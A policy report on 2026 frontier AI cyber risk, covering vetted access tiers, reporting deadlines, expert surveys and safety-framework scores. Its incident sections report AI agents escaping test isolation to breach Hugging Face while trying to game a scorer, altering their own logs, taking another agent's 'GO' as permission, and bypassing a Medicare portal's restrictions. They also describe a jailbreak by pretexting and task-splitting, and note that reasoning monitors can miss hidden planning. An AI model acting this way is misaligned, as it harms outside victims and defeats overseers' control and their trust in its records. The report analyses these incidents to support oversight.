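| **Public** | Claude Fable 5.2; GPT-6 Astra with standard safeguards | An ordinary account, with no professional vetting | General work; the developer blocks many cyber requests or sends them to a weaker model | Anthropic keeps Fable data for 30 days by default; OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions |
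| **Vetted professional** | Anthropic's Defense and Red Team tiers; Daybreak Blue and Red | Photo ID for individuals and registration details for organisations at Anthropic; identity and trust checks at OpenAI; proof of expertise for Anthropic's Red Team tier | Security work on systems the user owns or has permission to test; attack tools only at the higher tiers | Anthropic requires data retention, with some exemptions; OpenAI monitors use |
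| **Selected partner** | Project Glasswing, now part of Anthropic's Specialized tier; GPT-6 Cyber | Anthropic reviews each organisation with the US government; OpenAI requires separate approval and a verified security set-up | Anthropic allows high-risk tests of systems such as power grids; OpenAI allows specialised security work | As for vetted professionals; OpenAI requires a special monitoring set-up for customers that keep no data |
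| **Internal only** | GPT-6 Astra before release; GPT-6.1 Astra | The developer's own staff; OpenAI tests a model's alignment before internal use | Development, testing and research | OpenAI monitors everything that Astra and similar models do, including their written reasoning |

Anthropic's higher tiers also restrict how an approved organisation uses the model. A Red Team customer can have up to 75 users and a Specialized customer up to 25. Both must carry out background checks, use company-controlled devices and limit outgoing network traffic. If a customer exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. These rules make sense because a criminal who cannot pass the vetting may try to steal an account from someone who has passed it.

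Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference and attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic. It also approves access separately for each subject, so approval for cyber work does not loosen the filters on biology. Scientists who need those filters loosened have to apply to another programme. A developer that approved people for every subject at once would give penetration testers help with virology that they have no reason to need.

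Model names have become a poor guide to what is restricted. When testers turned off its safeguards, Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, outscored Mythos 5.1 on two of Anthropic's own hacking tests. Anthropic's programme now adjusts the filters on Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos. Any legal duty to vet users should similarly depend on which abilities a customer can use, since a rule that listed models by name would soon cover the wrong ones.

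### Who decides and who is left out

Developers make most of these decisions. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a customer's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but to the same company. EU and state laws on foundation models offer little help to a small security firm that believes Anthropic wrongly rejected it.

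The US government also influences some decisions. It helps review Specialized applicants, and the June order showed that it could remove access overnight. Other governments have less influence. After the suspension, Anthropic promised US officials earlier access to its models and safeguards for testing, but it later released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the UK's AISI.

Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best place for large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals from rejected applicants. It would need technical staff and quick procedures, since a hospital under attack cannot wait weeks for a hearing.

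*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described Glasswing as limited to "a few major technology companies". This fairly describes the launch partners, though less so the 40 or more other organisations. Starting with the launch partners was reasonable, because fixing a flaw in Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs the update. But a regional hospital also runs old or custom-built software that Microsoft and the Linux Foundation do not maintain.

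The October tiers admit many more people, including individual researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software, but some capable defenders will still struggle to qualify. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with certificates in offensive security, and show recent work for a client. Individuals must show a government-issued photo ID, which may deter researchers who work under a pseudonym. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, but says high demand is delaying Red Team decisions.

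Selling the results of the model's work, without letting customers prompt it, could help many of those who do not qualify for direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a particular output, such as an alert or a suggested repair. A hospital could use such a product without passing a review designed for professional hackers, and its staff could not ask the model for an exploit. A list of flaws in widely used open-source code would also be valuable to an attacker, so the products still need some check that customers own the code they scan.

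### Separating safety from commercial motives

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings, which gives them a reason to appear both capable and responsible. When OpenAI released Astra two days after declaring it a Critical cyber risk, OpenAI president Greg Brockman called the model a "generational leap" and suggested it might mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

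Outside tests indicate that Anthropic did not invent the danger to sell a product. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, and AISI's simulated attacks supported that conclusion. Anthropic may still have had a commercial motive for restricting access. A developer short of computing power would have had reason to limit an expensive model to 50 customers, and several Glasswing partners sell access to Anthropic's models through their clouds.

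According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the public version costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as the restricted version, Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic had restricted Mythos mainly to charge more for something scarce, the restricted version would probably cost more. The equal prices are slight further evidence against this simplest commercial explanation, though Anthropic could also gain from the contracts and reputation that come with serving banks and governments.

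A decision to loosen safeguards is just as hard to interpret. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, it expected the model's filters to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks, which would justify lighter filters, but a company losing customers to false alarms would also have loosened its filters.

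OpenAI gave up a product launch on the eve of its developer conference when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic released a competing model the same day. But OpenAI may also have had legal and commercial reasons to withhold the model, so the case does not clearly show safety prevailing over profit. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* describes a lawsuit in which Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents due that week. Releasing a model with known faults would have been legally risky. The model might also have sold badly, because businesses do not want an assistant that misreports its work.

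In that case, safety and commercial interest favoured the same decision. A regulator cannot rely on that always being so, particularly for misuse, because customers can be happy with a model that helps some of them harm other people. Requiring developers to set release criteria in advance and let outsiders check the results would be more useful than trying to work out the developers' motives.

### Whether defenders gained time

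Anthropic said in August that Glasswing had given defenders time to repair flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. This is plausible, since AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag suggests that a downloadable model with similar hacking ability would have appeared between August and November. Mythos Preview's lead over other closed models was shorter. In May, AISI found GPT-5.5 close behind it on AISI's longest hacking tasks, and OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.5 to the public, though with safeguards.

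The count of 10,000 flaws does not measure how much defenders gained from the restriction. Suppose the partners would have found 6,000 of them anyway with an older model and the same effort. The new model would then account for 4,000. If the partners had repaired half of those before attackers had a comparable model, the benefit would be 2,000 repairs. An actual estimate would need real figures in place of these invented ones, and would also have to subtract the attacks that excluded organisations could have prevented with earlier access.

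Withheld releases are even harder to judge, because nobody can observe the harm a release would have caused. The lack of strong evidence of misuse during GPT-2's staged release could mean that OpenAI's caution worked or that the model was never very dangerous. Similarly, if GPT-6.2 Astra causes no serious incidents, that will not show whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused any.

Developers could learn more from their programmes by comparing organisations that join at different times. About 50 organisations had Mythos Preview for eight weeks before Anthropic invited 150 more. Anthropic could count the serious flaws each group repaired in those eight weeks and the successful attacks each suffered in the following months. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic did not choose the first group at random, and large software companies repair flaws faster than most.

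The backlog of applications for Red Team access offers a better opportunity to measure how much access helps. Since some qualified applicants have to wait anyway, Anthropic could review applications in random order, with exceptions for emergencies. After a few months, comparing those admitted early with those still waiting would give a reasonable estimate.

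## What investigations of incidents found

Vetting customers and delaying releases do not help if a model causes harm while its developer is still training or testing it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems at that stage. No customer had requested the attacks, and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the largest one.

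### A customer as the attacker

Developers design most safeguards on released models for cases like the one Anthropic described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic believes the Chinese government sponsored the group. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made the main decisions.

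The group got past Claude's refusals by posing as a security company doing authorised tests and splitting the attack into small requests that looked harmless. Anthropic detected the activity through its monitoring in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it investigated, closed the group's accounts and warned the affected organisations.

The monitoring ended the group's access, but too late for some victims. Safeguards of this kind depend on there being a customer whose requests the model can refuse and whose account the developer can close. There is no such customer when a developer tests its own model, and the developer has often turned off refusals to see what the model can do.

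### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models on computers that it had tried to isolate from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI ran many copies of the models as agents, each with its own task. Some agents got around the isolation and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service. According to OpenAI's technical report, they obtained passwords and other credentials, limited internal data and four private collections of code.

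Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among them. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

OpenAI had not meant the agents to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

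The agents were mainly looking for a way to fool the test's automatic scorer. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and declined to take part. Others accepted another agent's word as permission. One agent stopped because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake in AISI's later tests when it treated an automatic reply as approval.

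### Warnings that did not stop the tests

The isolation failed partly because the agents exploited software flaws that nobody had known about. It is harder to excuse OpenAI's response to the warnings it received:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and found agents using a message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
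- **5 July:** After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.
- **19 July:** Another alarm led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. It connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day and made a public statement on 21 July.

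Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI realised that its own models were probably responsible. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July alarm did not understand why the message board mattered, although other staff had seen agents using one weeks earlier. The company also needed a rule about who must be told about such behaviour, and someone with the authority and duty to stop a test, because better isolation would not have fixed this problem.

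OpenAI had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

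Both estimates come from OpenAI, which had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. A monitor designed after an attack should detect that attack well. But the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, so a less refined monitor might also have caught them.

Developers may switch off refusals during a test because refusals can affect the model's score. A monitor that only alerts staff does not affect the score, so a law could let developers remove refusals and still require them to monitor the test.

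### What the outside investigators could examine

The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The records were so long that the researchers left much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

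OpenAI chose which subjects and dates the investigators could cover. The investigation left out the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The evidence about what the agents did is therefore independently supported, but the account of how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings comes only from OpenAI. The company deserves credit for publishing details that reflect badly on it, but outsiders cannot tell whether it left out others.

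OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. It also acknowledged that, in some editorial decisions, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about this risk.

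### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July and that the tests dated back to April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

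Anthropic had configured the tests incorrectly, so this was also a containment failure, though a more ordinary one than OpenAI's. A developer can check for this kind of error, unlike an unknown software flaw, by having a second person confirm before each test that the model cannot reach real targets. The case also makes it harder to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as the result of one company's unusual research model, because Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected customers.

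### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, almost a month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to research spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, describes an internal agent without a public model's usual safeguards. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent turned to the Medicare site and got past the restrictions there.

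The harm was small when an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian Medicare web portal. OpenAI found that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described the impact as "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The main problem was the lack of an effective limit on what the agent could do on the internet, rather than a lack of containment, because the agent needed the internet for its research. When a website refused its request, the agent should have stopped that line of research or asked a person, but it treated the refusal as an obstacle. A permission system could let an agent read public pages but block it from sending commands to a server or creating files there.

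OpenAI was also slow to notice the breach and then to report it. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, during a review of past activity that it began after the Hugging Face attack. The table adds the dates by which OpenAI would have had to report the breach if American and EU deadlines had applied.

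| Date in 2026 | Event or deadline | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| **18 June** | The agent enters the Medicare site | 0 |
| **11 August** | OpenAI discovers the breach | 54 |
| **14 August** | A 72-hour deadline, as in New York and Illinois, would expire | 57 |
| **16 August** | The EU Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches would expire | 59 |
| **26 August** | California's 15-day deadline would expire | 69 |
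| **10 September** | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the site | 84 |
| **11 September** | The agency's staff read the email | 85 |
| **15 September** | The agency takes the site offline and Australia's cyber intelligence agency learns of the breach | 89 |
| **19 September** | The prime minister's office learns of it | 93 |

OpenAI would have missed all of these deadlines by at least two weeks, but none of them required it to tell Australia. Reports under the EU Code go to the AI Office, and the breach would almost certainly have fallen outside the state laws' narrow definitions of an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that reporting was currently up to them, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

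Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared early findings sooner. The EU Code avoids this problem by separating a short first report from later updates and a final analysis. A website's owner can use the first report to fix the weakness, even if nobody yet knows why the agent acted as it did.

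The government also lost time. OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked only once a day. The staff then took until 15 September to confirm the weakness and switch off the site. Developers should have used a more direct route for something this unusual, but a government that requires urgent reports must also provide an address that someone monitors at all hours.

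### Deadlines that start with awareness

OpenAI did not discover the breach for 54 days, so even the strictest deadline in the table would have left Australia uninformed for 57. Deadlines reasonably start when a developer becomes aware of an incident, because it cannot report what it does not know about. But this means a developer that rarely checks its agents' activity can go months without having to report an incident.

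A law could solve this by also setting a time limit for checking. Suppose OpenAI had been required to review its agents' activity on outside systems within seven days, and to report any break-in within 72 hours of finding it. Australia would have heard by 28 June, unless the review missed the breach.

This requirement would have been hard to meet with human reviewers. Information Age reports that OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Automated monitoring makes the requirement more realistic. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches models live during tests. He said this had let OpenAI notify the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another case of improper access.

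Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that on 16 September OpenAI published its own rules for disclosing incidents, along with six incident reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. Under these rules, incidents affecting another organisation go on a "Slow Track". Delaying publication while the victim repairs its systems can be sensible, because other attackers might exploit the same weakness, but that is no reason to delay telling the victim.

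### Whether the AI Act covers tests before release

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over foundation models on 2 August, soon after the Hugging Face attack. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions under Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. Constantin reports that the office asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. She also cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

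In November, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the companies had submitted incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* also quotes her as saying that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing.

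Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to such incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that internal research models and tests before release generally fall outside the Act. On this reading, the Act never covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not plan to sell it.

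One possible reply is that Article 2 keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act, and agents that break into a real company's systems are acting outside the laboratory. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside a laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly.

The EU Code offers more support because it calls for developers to assess and reduce risks throughout development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. However, a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to something the Act excludes. The AI Office has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack and is available to OpenAI's customers. Once a model is on the market, its developer must keep managing its risks and protecting it, and it would be odd if those duties lapsed whenever the developer ran another test.

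The exclusion made more sense for narrower systems such as the hiring tool, which can't harm anyone until an employer uses it. An agent with hacking skills can harm outsiders as soon as it reaches the internet, even if no one sells it. If the narrower reading of Article 2 is correct, EU legislators should amend the exclusion for models with such capabilities instead of relying on the AI Office to work around it.

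### Australia's rapid review

Australia reviewed its rules within about seven weeks. The prime minister's department led a review of the Medicare breach that produced 18 recommendations. The government accepted them on 10 November and announced a law for developers of the most advanced models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) highlights a recommendation to consider mandatory reporting, within a set time, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents.

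The review also recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents, weaknesses and near misses. Near misses matter because they often precede incidents. OpenAI's observation in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission would probably have counted as a near miss. If the company had been required to report it, someone outside might have asked why the tests were continuing.

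The protections would be similar to Australia's existing limits on how the government can use information that companies disclose about cyberattacks. They are meant to encourage companies to report early by restricting the use of those reports as evidence against them. The review also recommended considering changes to criminal law for serious misconduct. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes one option, a separate offence of failing to prevent harm by a model.

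These two ideas could conflict, because a company that fears prosecution for whatever it finds has a reason to search less carefully. The government could reduce the conflict by protecting companies that search thoroughly and report on time, and reserving criminal penalties for those that conceal incidents or ignore repeated warnings. Piper Alderman points out that the announcement of the planned law did not mention the protections, so it is unclear whether the final version will include them.

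### More monitoring and its limits

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model that can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in the more capable Astra class, the requirement covers every use with tools. Automatic alerts go to researchers and security staff. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

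The 30-minute rule is probably the most useful of these changes. On 27 June, OpenAI staff investigated an alarm but let the test continue. Under the new rule, uncertainty is a reason to stop. But frequent false alarms would make the rule disruptive, and might tempt staff to declare an alarm false to keep a test running. OpenAI could check for this by having people outside the project review a sample of dismissed alarms.

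Monitoring also depends on an accurate record of what an agent did. The agents in the Hugging Face attack looked for ways to alter their own records because they thought the scorer would read those records. METR found that they had altered parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, though only on a small scale. In those cases, the record showed a different command from the one the agent ran. Developers therefore need some logs that the agents cannot reach, such as records of network traffic kept on a separate system.

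A model may also plan something without writing it down. OpenAI's later analysis was possible because the agents wrote down their plans, but future models may not do so. Training could make hidden planning more likely. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

### Pausing training and deciding when to resume

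OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment work. Axios reported in August that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted that run on 28 August, two days after publishing its report on the attack.

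A pause lets a developer repair its systems without agents attacking them at the same time. OpenAI took its pause seriously enough to accept substantial costs and delays. But the company chose when to stop, what to fix and when to start again, and competitors, regulators and the public could not easily judge whether two weeks was enough.

A safety case for training would make that decision easier to check. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the developer can continue training a model without unacceptable risk. For a model with hacking skills, the developer might argue that the agents cannot reach outside systems, that monitors would quickly detect an attempt, and that staff would stop the run in time. OpenAI's use of smaller runs to gather evidence before restarting the largest one follows similar reasoning.

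A safety case written in early May would probably have been wrong. OpenAI had tested the isolation and believed it worked, so an outside reviewer might well have accepted the argument. The safety case would have helped later that month, when staff saw an agent reach the internet. That observation would have contradicted its first claim, and under a rule requiring a valid safety case, OpenAI would have had to stop the affected runs until it fixed the problem.

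Such a rule needs a clear trigger and a reviewer who does not depend on the project's success. Requiring developers to update the case only once a year would do little during a two-month training run, and would be excessive for a small model that cannot hack or use tools. Applying the requirement only to models above a stated level of capability would limit the burden, provided developers test for that capability during training as well as at the end.

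### How often incidents happen

The disclosed incidents prove that models can attack outsiders during testing, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. This count has no clear denominator, and the cases vary in severity.

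The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how thoroughly it searches. Suppose two developers each have 40 incidents in a billion tests. If one searches all its records and reports 40, while the other searches a tenth of them and reports four, the more careful developer will look ten times as dangerous. Anthropic told the Australian parliament that it had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases involving Australian websites. This is reassuring only to the extent that the search would have detected such a case.

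Companies also differ in what they call an incident. One may count every attempt to reach a forbidden website, and another only successful break-ins. Victims supply some independent evidence, as Hugging Face did, but many may never notice a brief intrusion. Services Australia apparently learned about the Medicare breach only from OpenAI's email.

Serious incidents are so rare that reading a random sample of records would not be enough to estimate their true rate. If one run in ten million leads to a break-in, a sample of 100,000 runs would almost certainly contain none. A developer could instead have outsiders plant realistic examples of misconduct in its records and measure how many its monitors find. If the monitors found 60% of the planted examples and 30 real incidents, the estimated total would be about 50 real incidents. This estimate would be too low if real agents hid their actions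 better than the planted examples did, but it would still be more informative than a count of the incidents each company happened to find.

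## Expert surveys and audits of developers' safety frameworks

Incident counts are still too patchy to show which safeguards prevent harm. In the meantime, legislators have relied on the judgement of experts, who wrote the EU Code, and on developers' own safety frameworks.

### What 76 experts thought would work

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 76 of 303 invited specialists judged safeguards for the most capable foundation models. The respondents worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons risks or discrimination.

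The experts rated 27 measures drawn from earlier literature. They used a five-point scale to indicate how much they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Everyone rated the measures for all four, so specialists in discrimination also judged safeguards against biological weapons. Each respondent then chose the ten measures they thought would work best in combination.

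Eight measures did well on both the ratings and the choices. The ranges in the table show the lowest and highest agreement across the risks.

| Measure | What it involves | Share who agreed it would work |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident reports and security information sharing** | Telling governments and others about harms, near misses and security threats | 70–91% |
| **Risk assessment before release** | Examining foreseeable misuse and testing for dangerous capabilities | 70–86% |
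| **Whistleblower protection** | Safe ways for staff to raise concerns | 66–75% |
| **Outside review of the developer's tests** | Specialists check how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities | 63–83% |
| **Third-party audits before release** | Outsiders assess the model's safety, with access that lets them retrain it or examine it in other ways | 62–87% |
| **Risk-focused governance** | For example, a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and internal auditors | 59–79% |
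| **Intolerable-risk thresholds** | An outside body sets limits, and the developer stops at once if a model crosses them | 51–78% |
| **Input and output filtering** | Watching for dangerous requests and answers | 51–84% |

Almost two-thirds of respondents put third-party audits among their ten measures, and 98% considered them technically feasible. But the order of the eight measures means little, because with only 76 respondents, a different group of experts could easily have scored a measure ten points higher or lower.

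Since the survey, laws and codes have adopted most of these measures in some form. The main exception is the threshold for intolerable risk. Respondents rated thresholds set by a regulator or standards body, but the EU Code and the state laws let developers set their own.

Some of the ratings may also be out of date. Respondents judged filters before Anthropic published its tests of them. They called "know your customer" checks infeasible more often than any other measure (9% did so), yet Anthropic and OpenAI now check the identities of customers who want fewer cyber safeguards. None of the 27 measures dealt specifically with containing or monitoring a model during its developer's own tests, and the attack on Hugging Face began during such tests.

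About 52 of the 303 people invited were from industry, but only six of them completed the survey, compared with more than a quarter of the academics. Developers' staff have an interest in avoiding new duties, but they also know more than most academics about what carrying them out would involve. The survey left out experts on jobs, education and the creative industries. Its lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for several of the measures.

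Agreement among experts doesn't show that a measure works. A respondent could agree that audits reduce risk whether they expected a reduction of 1% or 50%, and the survey did not account for costs. Expert expectations can also be badly wrong. In a biology trial by Hong and colleagues, far fewer beginners succeeded than the researchers had planned for.

Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. They acknowledge that this may have made the measures look more effective than they would be in practice.

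The assumption about regulators looks optimistic for many countries. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used 22 indicators to examine public information about 24 countries. It found relatively stable arrangements for setting standards in 16 of them. Only six had such arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, the measure that the experts rated most highly, and only five had them for reducing risks and controlling deployment.

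These figures describe countries' readiness, including the work of companies and researchers, and the World Internet Conference warns against reading them as a ranking. They also depend on what each country publishes, so a country with good rules that nobody enforces could score higher than one whose agencies work effectively in private.

### How a safety framework works

Most rules in a safety framework have an if-then form: if tests show that a model has a named capability, the developer must apply stronger safeguards. A strict framework also includes rules for what happens if those safeguards are not ready.

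Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, against both misuse and theft of the weights if a model had enough biological knowledge to help someone create a dangerous weapon. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

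Anthropic says this rule worked. The company developed its input and output filters to meet the ASL-3 standard, which it first applied in May 2025. It might have built the filters anyway, but a written requirement made it harder to put them off in favour of a product launch. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's publication.

The "if" part of a rule can be harder to apply than it looks. Version 3.0 of the policy had a threshold for models that speed up AI research so much that two years of progress take one. Anthropic explains in its revision log (2026) that readers could take this to mean doubling either the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Suppose a model doubles researchers' output, but capabilities improve only 1.3 times as fast because experiments must wait for scarce chips. The model would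 cross the threshold on the second reading but not on the first. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress.

Applying even a clear threshold requires judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. This was sensible, because a rule that applies only after a definite result gives no protection while the result is uncertain.

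The policy has since changed substantially. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. Since version 3.0, the full map from capabilities to safeguards has described what Anthropic thinks all developers should do together. A separate set of safeguards covers what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do.

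### What twelve frameworks promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and up to 100% for a full and exemplary treatment. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

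Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the twelve companies' best answer on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Identifying risks** | 16% | 47% |
| **Analysing risks and setting limits** | 17% | 39% |
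| **Safeguards and monitoring** | 21% | 54% |
| **Governance** | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | 18% | 54% |

The large gap in governance is hard to excuse, because banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. Eight of the twelve frameworks scored zero for an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. The scores for analysing risks are easier to understand, because nobody has a well-established way to calculate how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe.

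The frameworks often listed possible safeguards against misuse without committing to them. OpenAI described "potential safeguards" for models at its High level, and Google DeepMind listed measures that it "may include". Anthropic gave details for its lower level of safeguards but mostly described broad aims for ASL-3. None of the twelve frameworks set a measurable target, such as attackers succeeding in fewer than 1% of attempts. Without one, if testers got past a developer's filters 5% of the time, readers could not tell whether the developer had kept its commitments.

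Companies were more precise about security. Amazon, for example, named the encryption standards it used. Measures against loss of control scored lowest of all the safeguards, with a median of 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. The incidents of 2026 suggest that the problem goes beyond poor documentation.

The scores should be read with some care. Low marks were to be expected because the assessment compares a young industry with much older ones. It also measures whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is adequate, so a company could score well for defining a capability threshold that it had set far too high. Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind, although a broader assessment that included other evidence put Google DeepMind well ahead. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

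The last column of the table may make improvement look easier than it is. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best answer came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading developers. A company without very dangerous models can easily make ambitious promises, since it may never have to keep them.

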